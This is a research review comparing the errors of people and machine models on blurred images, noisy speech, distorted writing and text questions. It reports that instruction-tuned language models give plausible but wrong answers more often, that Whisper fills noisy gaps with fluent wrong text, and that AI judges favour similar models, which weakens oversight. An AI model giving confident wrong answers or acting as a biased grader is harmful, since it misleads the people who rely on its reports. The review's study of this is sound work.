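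Human judgements are too expensive to collect for millions of pictures, so in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) built a "teacher" model that imitates these judgements. They adjusted the output of a large vision model to predict people's choices in an existing dataset. The teacher predicted 61.7% of the choices correctly, close to the 66.7% limit set by disagreement among people. The researchers then grouped ImageNet pictures into clusters, drew sets of three from them and had the teacher estimate the probability that each picture was the odd one out.

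Other models, the "students", learned to reproduce these probabilities. Training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability for a picture and q is the student's. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match. If the teacher gives three pictures probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 and the student gives them 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, the divergence is 0.34.

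Training changed the models most on broad distinctions, such as whether a lizard belongs with a fish or a fruit. On new human judgements of these distinctions, the original models scored between 36 and 57%, and one was barely better than guessing. After training, they scored between 66 and 69%. Two people agree on only 62%, but the models can exceed that because they are compared with the majority answer. The models' uncertainty also matched human hesitation more closely, as its correlation with people's response times on these distinctions rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

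The training also improved accuracy under distribution shift. Every model the researchers tested did better on BREEDS, where the training and test pictures show different subgroups of the same category. For example, a model might learn "dog" from some breeds and have to recognise others. Some improvement on BREEDS is to be expected, because the training teaches models to place members of a category close together, which is what the test requires. Every model also improved on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

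Neither test measures whether a model and a person fail on the same pictures, and neither uses blur or noise. This training could well change a model's wrong labels more than the set of pictures it misses. A model that has learned to place cats near dogs and far from bottles should be more likely to call a blurred cat a dog, which would raise misclassification agreement even if error consistency stayed the same. Running the same models on the model-vs-human pictures before and after training would test this.

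## Do the methods carry over to speech and text?

The methods developed for images carry over to speech fairly well, because an experimenter can add noise to a recording in steps, just as they can blur a photograph. The methods are harder to apply to text, because there is no agreed way to make a question or document gradually more unusual.

### Grading a noisy recording

The usual severity setting for speech is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the speech relative to that of the noise, in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the two are equally powerful. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at −2.5 dB the noise has almost twice the power of the speech.

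Listeners usually write down what they heard instead of choosing from a list. Researchers then line up the transcript with the N words actually spoken and count the wrong words (substitutions, S), the missing words (deletions, D) and the added words (insertions, I):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Word accuracy is 1 minus this rate. Someone who gets one word wrong in a ten-word sentence and leaves out another has a word accuracy of 80%. A system that adds 30 invented words to the same sentence has an error rate of at least 300%, so its word accuracy is negative.

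When listeners transcribe speech freely, the guess rate in the psychometric function (the curve relating signal strength to accuracy) is close to zero. The threshold on this curve is called the speech reception threshold, and it is the signal-to-noise ratio at which a listener recognises half of the words. Audiologists use it to diagnose hearing loss, so a model's threshold can be compared with established norms for human hearing. There are no such norms for recognising blurred photographs.

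*Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals* (Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues, 2025) measured this threshold for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. On unpredictable sentences in US English, the largest version performed like a person with mild hearing loss. With German speech, its threshold was 4.9 dB worse, so the speech needed about three times as much power relative to the noise. In rooms with echoes, the gap between Whisper and people was at least 5.9 dB. Hoffner and colleagues estimate that the same model can beat people with normal hearing on US English without echoes, presumably when the sentences are easier to predict. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* describes a similar range for modern recognisers, from normal to mildly impaired hearing.

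### Speech cut into pieces

Hearing researchers have distorted speech in more elaborate ways since the 1950s. In *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022) repeated many of these experiments on convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks. They cut recordings into short windows, altered each one and joined them up again. The length of the window sets the severity of the distortion.

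People understand speech perfectly when each 5 to 50 ms window of it is reversed, and they still understand some of it when the windows exceed 100 ms. The networks' accuracy changed with window length in much the same way. When the researchers instead shuffled the sound samples within each window, the networks failed at windows of about 2 ms, much as people do. Both people and networks also handle slowed speech better than sped-up speech.

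The networks differed more from each other, and from people, when noise or silence replaced half the windows. A transformer pretrained on unlabelled recordings came closest to the human pattern.

The networks failed most clearly on "repackaged" speech, which is sped up and then cut into pieces separated by short silences. People struggle to follow a recording at two or three times its normal speed, but they recover much of their accuracy when the silences are added. They do best when the silences restore the recording's original length, but every network got steadily worse as the silences grew longer. One explanation is that the silences restore a rhythm that the brain needs to divide speech into units.

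Adolfi and colleagues argue that different training or larger networks wouldn't fix this and that the architecture would have to change. But they didn't train any network on repackaged speech, so their claim is a prediction.

The matching curves are also weaker evidence of similarity than they seem. If speech carries most of its information at certain timescales, any system that uses this information will fail when those timescales are disrupted, as Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge. They took the human curves from earlier publications and compared the shapes of the human and network curves by eye, which can't show whether people and networks misheard the same sentences.

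Weerts, Rosen and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychometrics of Automatic Speech Recognition*, compared recognisers with people on another series of standard hearing tests, including clipped sound and competing talkers. Some systems resembled people on some tests, but all of them differed from people in how they used the fine timing of the sound and the periodicity of speech. The newer, more accurate systems tended to match people better. This is more encouraging than the early image results, in which AlexNet agreed with people about as well as much newer networks did. Still, Weerts and colleagues concluded that no system was yet a strong stand-in for human hearing.

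### Accurate recognisers with other errors

In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, Patman and Chodroff (2024) compared native speakers of British English with two sizes of Whisper, including the largest, and an older recogniser, wav2vec 2.0. They used recordings made with and without face masks and added either steady noise with the spectrum of speech or the sounds of a pub, at several signal-to-noise ratios. The largest Whisper beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it equalled them. The listeners beat the smaller Whisper and wav2vec 2.0.

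People and the models made different kinds of mistakes. According to the University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, people who missed part of a sentence tended to write down a grammatical fragment. In the hardest conditions, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish, while Whisper tended to complete the sentence with something fluent but wrong. Whisper's errors would therefore be harder for a reader to notice. The largest version of Whisper was trained on more than 500 years of recorded speech, so its accuracy doesn't show that it learns as people do.

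*Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise* (2024) reports a similar result. Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners, but its answers differed substantially from theirs, especially at low signal-to-noise ratios.

*Too Good to Be True* (De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) compared people and recognisers on the same recordings. Twenty people transcribed clean speech, speech with added noise at −2.5 to 10 dB, and the same noisy speech after processing by each of five noise-removal programs. They could replay the recordings, which lasted 11 seconds on average. The table shows word accuracy in percent for four of the seven versions. NCSN++M and SGMSE+ are two of the noise-removal programs.

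| Observer | Clean | Noisy | After NCSN++M | After SGMSE+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 85.6 | 81.2 | 69.0 |
| QuartzNet | 94.6 | 58.2 | 71.2 | 59.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 96.1 | 70.2 | 81.1 | 68.5 |
| Whisper Base | 97.4 | 85.4 | 83.0 | 64.4 |
| Parakeet | 97.0 | 95.0 | 89.8 | 73.4 |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 77.9 |

People understood the noisy speech better than any version from which a program had removed the noise, because the programs also damage the speech. Whisper and Parakeet, which were trained on large amounts of noisy speech, also did better on the unprocessed version. QuartzNet and wav2vec 2.0 did better after most of the programs had removed the noise, so the order of difficulty for these two systems differed from the order for people. De Oliveira and colleagues' figures show that Whisper Base did not beat the listeners in every condition, although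 they write that Whisper and Parakeet did.

Across all recordings and versions, each recogniser's word accuracy had a correlation of between 0.73 and 0.87 with people's, and the newer systems had the higher values. Part of this correlation arises because some recordings are clean and easy for everybody, just as pooling mild and severe blur raises error consistency. The numbers of people and recordings also imply only two listeners per version of a recording. Without a correlation between one listener and another, it is hard to say how close 0.87 is to the human level.

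The researchers also had to count every negative word accuracy as zero. Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase over and over, which gave it a word accuracy as low as −2,061% on one recording. Without the adjustment, the correlation between people and the English-only version of Whisper Base fell from 0.82 to 0.32. The adjustment keeps a few recordings from dominating the result, but it also hides how far some errors are from anything a listener would write.

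People and machines can also differ in what helps them. *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) describes a way of changing the timing of speech that helped second-language listeners with easily confused words. The method barely helped Whisper, whose error rate on those words fell most, from 21.4% to 16.4%, when the researchers slowed the speech throughout.

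However, transcription may underestimate what people hear. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) studied synthetic sounds that recognisers accept as spoken commands but that people reportedly hear as meaningless noise. People couldn't transcribe these sounds freely, but they could distinguish them from closely matched non-speech sounds, complete common phrases that began in them, and solve simple arithmetic problems posed in them. A comparison based only on transcripts would have missed this overlap between people and machines.

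### Writing that people can read

Distorted writing lies between images and text. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut up the characters of 100 four-character Chinese idioms and recombined the pieces into new shapes. They also split 100 eight-letter English words in half and printed one half in red over the other in green, so that the "hard" and "ware" of "hardware", for example, overlapped.

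Ten native readers of each script identified every item. None of the nine VLMs read more than 20% of the English words. With its best prompt, Claude Opus 4.1 read 5.2% of the idioms and GPT-5 read 5.0%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't describe the best models of late 2026.

The prompts may have made the English task harder than necessary. The more detailed one described the halves as "diagonally fused together", which is a poor description of red letters printed over green ones. The models still did better with this prompt than with one that only asked what text was in the image. A prompt that described the colours correctly would make the test fairer, since the readers could see how the words were made.

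For models, some words were much easier than others. Across models and prompts, 55.6% of attempts at "keyboard" succeeded, but none at "hardware" did. People noticed no meaningful difference in difficulty. This is good evidence that models and people find different things hard, but it doesn't establish whether they make similar errors, because the people made none. To compare errors, the writing would have to be hard enough that people sometimes misread it, for example because it was shown only briefly. Zhang and colleagues used only one severity of each distortion.

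### Difficulty concordance

When the input is ordinary text, researchers can still ask whether models fail on the tasks that people find hard. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) say a model has high difficulty concordance if its accuracy falls as tasks become harder for people. People can then judge from their own experience which tasks to trust it with.

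One study tested three families of language model on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. It graded difficulty by properties that make a task harder for people, such as how many digits have to be carried in a sum, and checked the grades against people's judgements. The models did better on tasks that people find easy, but no level of difficulty was low enough for people to rely on them completely, even with the larger models trained to follow instructions. Those models were also less likely than earlier ones to decline to answer, and more likely to give answers that were plausible but wrong.

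Concordance and reliability are therefore separate. Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy tasks, 80% of moderate ones and 40% of hard ones. Its concordance is high, but a person who stops checking its answers to easy tasks will miss an error in one of every 20.

The most recent models in that study were from GPT-4's generation. A study of document search offers some evidence about newer models, but it looks at which questions people and models miss and doesn't grade the questions in advance.

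### Equal accuracy on different questions

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) describes a test in which people and agents answered 500 questions about 800 PDF documents. An agent here is a language model that can search the documents several times before it answers. People used the same search engine. People and the best agent, which ran on Gemini 3 Pro, each answered about 82% of the questions correctly.

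| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 360 | 54 |
| People wrong | 53 | 33 |

They had 33 missed questions in common, compared with about 15 expected by chance. The published kappa is 0.24. Kappa was lower between people and the other agents, down to 0.06, but about 0.4 to 0.6 between agents of similar ability. The agents therefore shared more of their failures with each other than with people, as the image networks did.

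People and the agent also failed for different reasons. In 64% of the errors that only people made, they had found the right page but misread it. One person, for example, was asked which trousers a dress code did not allow and listed the ones it did. When only the agent was wrong, it had failed to find the right document in 43% of cases and had misread the right page in another 43%.

This is also evidence of a limited match between the questions that are hard for people and those that are hard for newer models. For 24 of the 86 questions people missed, at least 70% of the models answered correctly.

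The gap in kappa is hard to interpret. The published comparison has no kappa between one person and another, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from ordinary human lapses. The lowest values may also partly reflect low accuracy. The weakest agent got only 19.5% of the questions right, which limited its kappa with people to about 0.10, whichever questions those were. This limit doesn't apply to Gemini 3 Pro, which was as accurate as people.

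The choice of questions probably raised agreement among the agents as well. The researchers reserved a fifth of the test for questions that no model could solve at the time and favoured others that separated strong models from weak ones. Models of similar ability tend to succeed and fail together on such questions. A random sample of questions would give a fairer estimate of agreement.

### When one model judges another

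Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapt Cohen's kappa so that it also takes account of which wrong answers two models give and how sure they are of each answer. For a multiple-choice question, they multiply the probabilities that two models give to each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, o. If every question has m options, the expected agreement is

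e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer. The second term assumes that unrelated models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. The adapted kappa is again (o − e) / (1 − e).

Suppose two models answer questions with four options, are always certain and are each right 70% of the time. They are both right on 60% of the questions and both wrong on 20%. Ordinary error consistency is 0.52, whichever wrong answers they give. For the adapted kappa, expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3, or 0.52. If the models give the same wrong answer on 15% of the questions, observed agreement is 0.75 and the adapted kappa is 0.48. If they do so on 5%, the adapted kappa is 0.27. The adapted kappa thus combines whether the models fail on the same questions with whether they give the same wrong answers. The image studies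 measure these separately.

Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They also found that when one language model grades another's answers, it favours models similar to itself. A judge that shares a model's mistaken belief can mark the wrong answer as right, so a second model is a weaker check than you would expect from its accuracy.

The danger is smaller if the judge has the correct answers. The document-search study used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade the agents' answers and gave it the answer key. On 200 answers that humans also graded, it accepted 98% of the correct ones and none of the wrong ones.

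### Text has no decibels

The experiments with speech and distorted writing vary distribution shift, because they alter the input without changing its meaning. The other three studies don't vary it, so they can't show whether people and language models become more or less alike as text becomes less familiar. Zhou and colleagues vary task difficulty, while the document-search study and Goel and colleagues compare errors on ordinary questions.

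An experimenter can set the share of misspelled letters in a text, but has no similar scale for unfamiliar dialects or legal jargon, and no way to equate an amount of jargon with a number of misspellings. Rewording a question may also change its correct answer, whereas blurring a photo of a cat doesn't change its correct label.

Researchers could in principle use human accuracy to put such changes on one scale, as the OOD score does for images. But that score divides the loss in accuracy by the spread among people on unaltered inputs, and people differ far more in what they know than in how well they recognise clear photographs. Suppose average accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when a researcher rewrites some chemistry questions in an unfamiliar style. With the spread found for clear photographs, 0.28 on the logit scale, the score would be −3.5. If the readers ranged from schoolchildren to chemists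 and had a spread of 0.8, the score would be only −1.2. To use a common scale, researchers would first have to agree on which group of readers to test.

It is also hard to tell what is unfamiliar to a language model. In the document-search study, six models answered an average of 11.2% of the questions correctly without being given the documents. The researchers attribute about 8 percentage points of this to facts the models had memorised from public documents.
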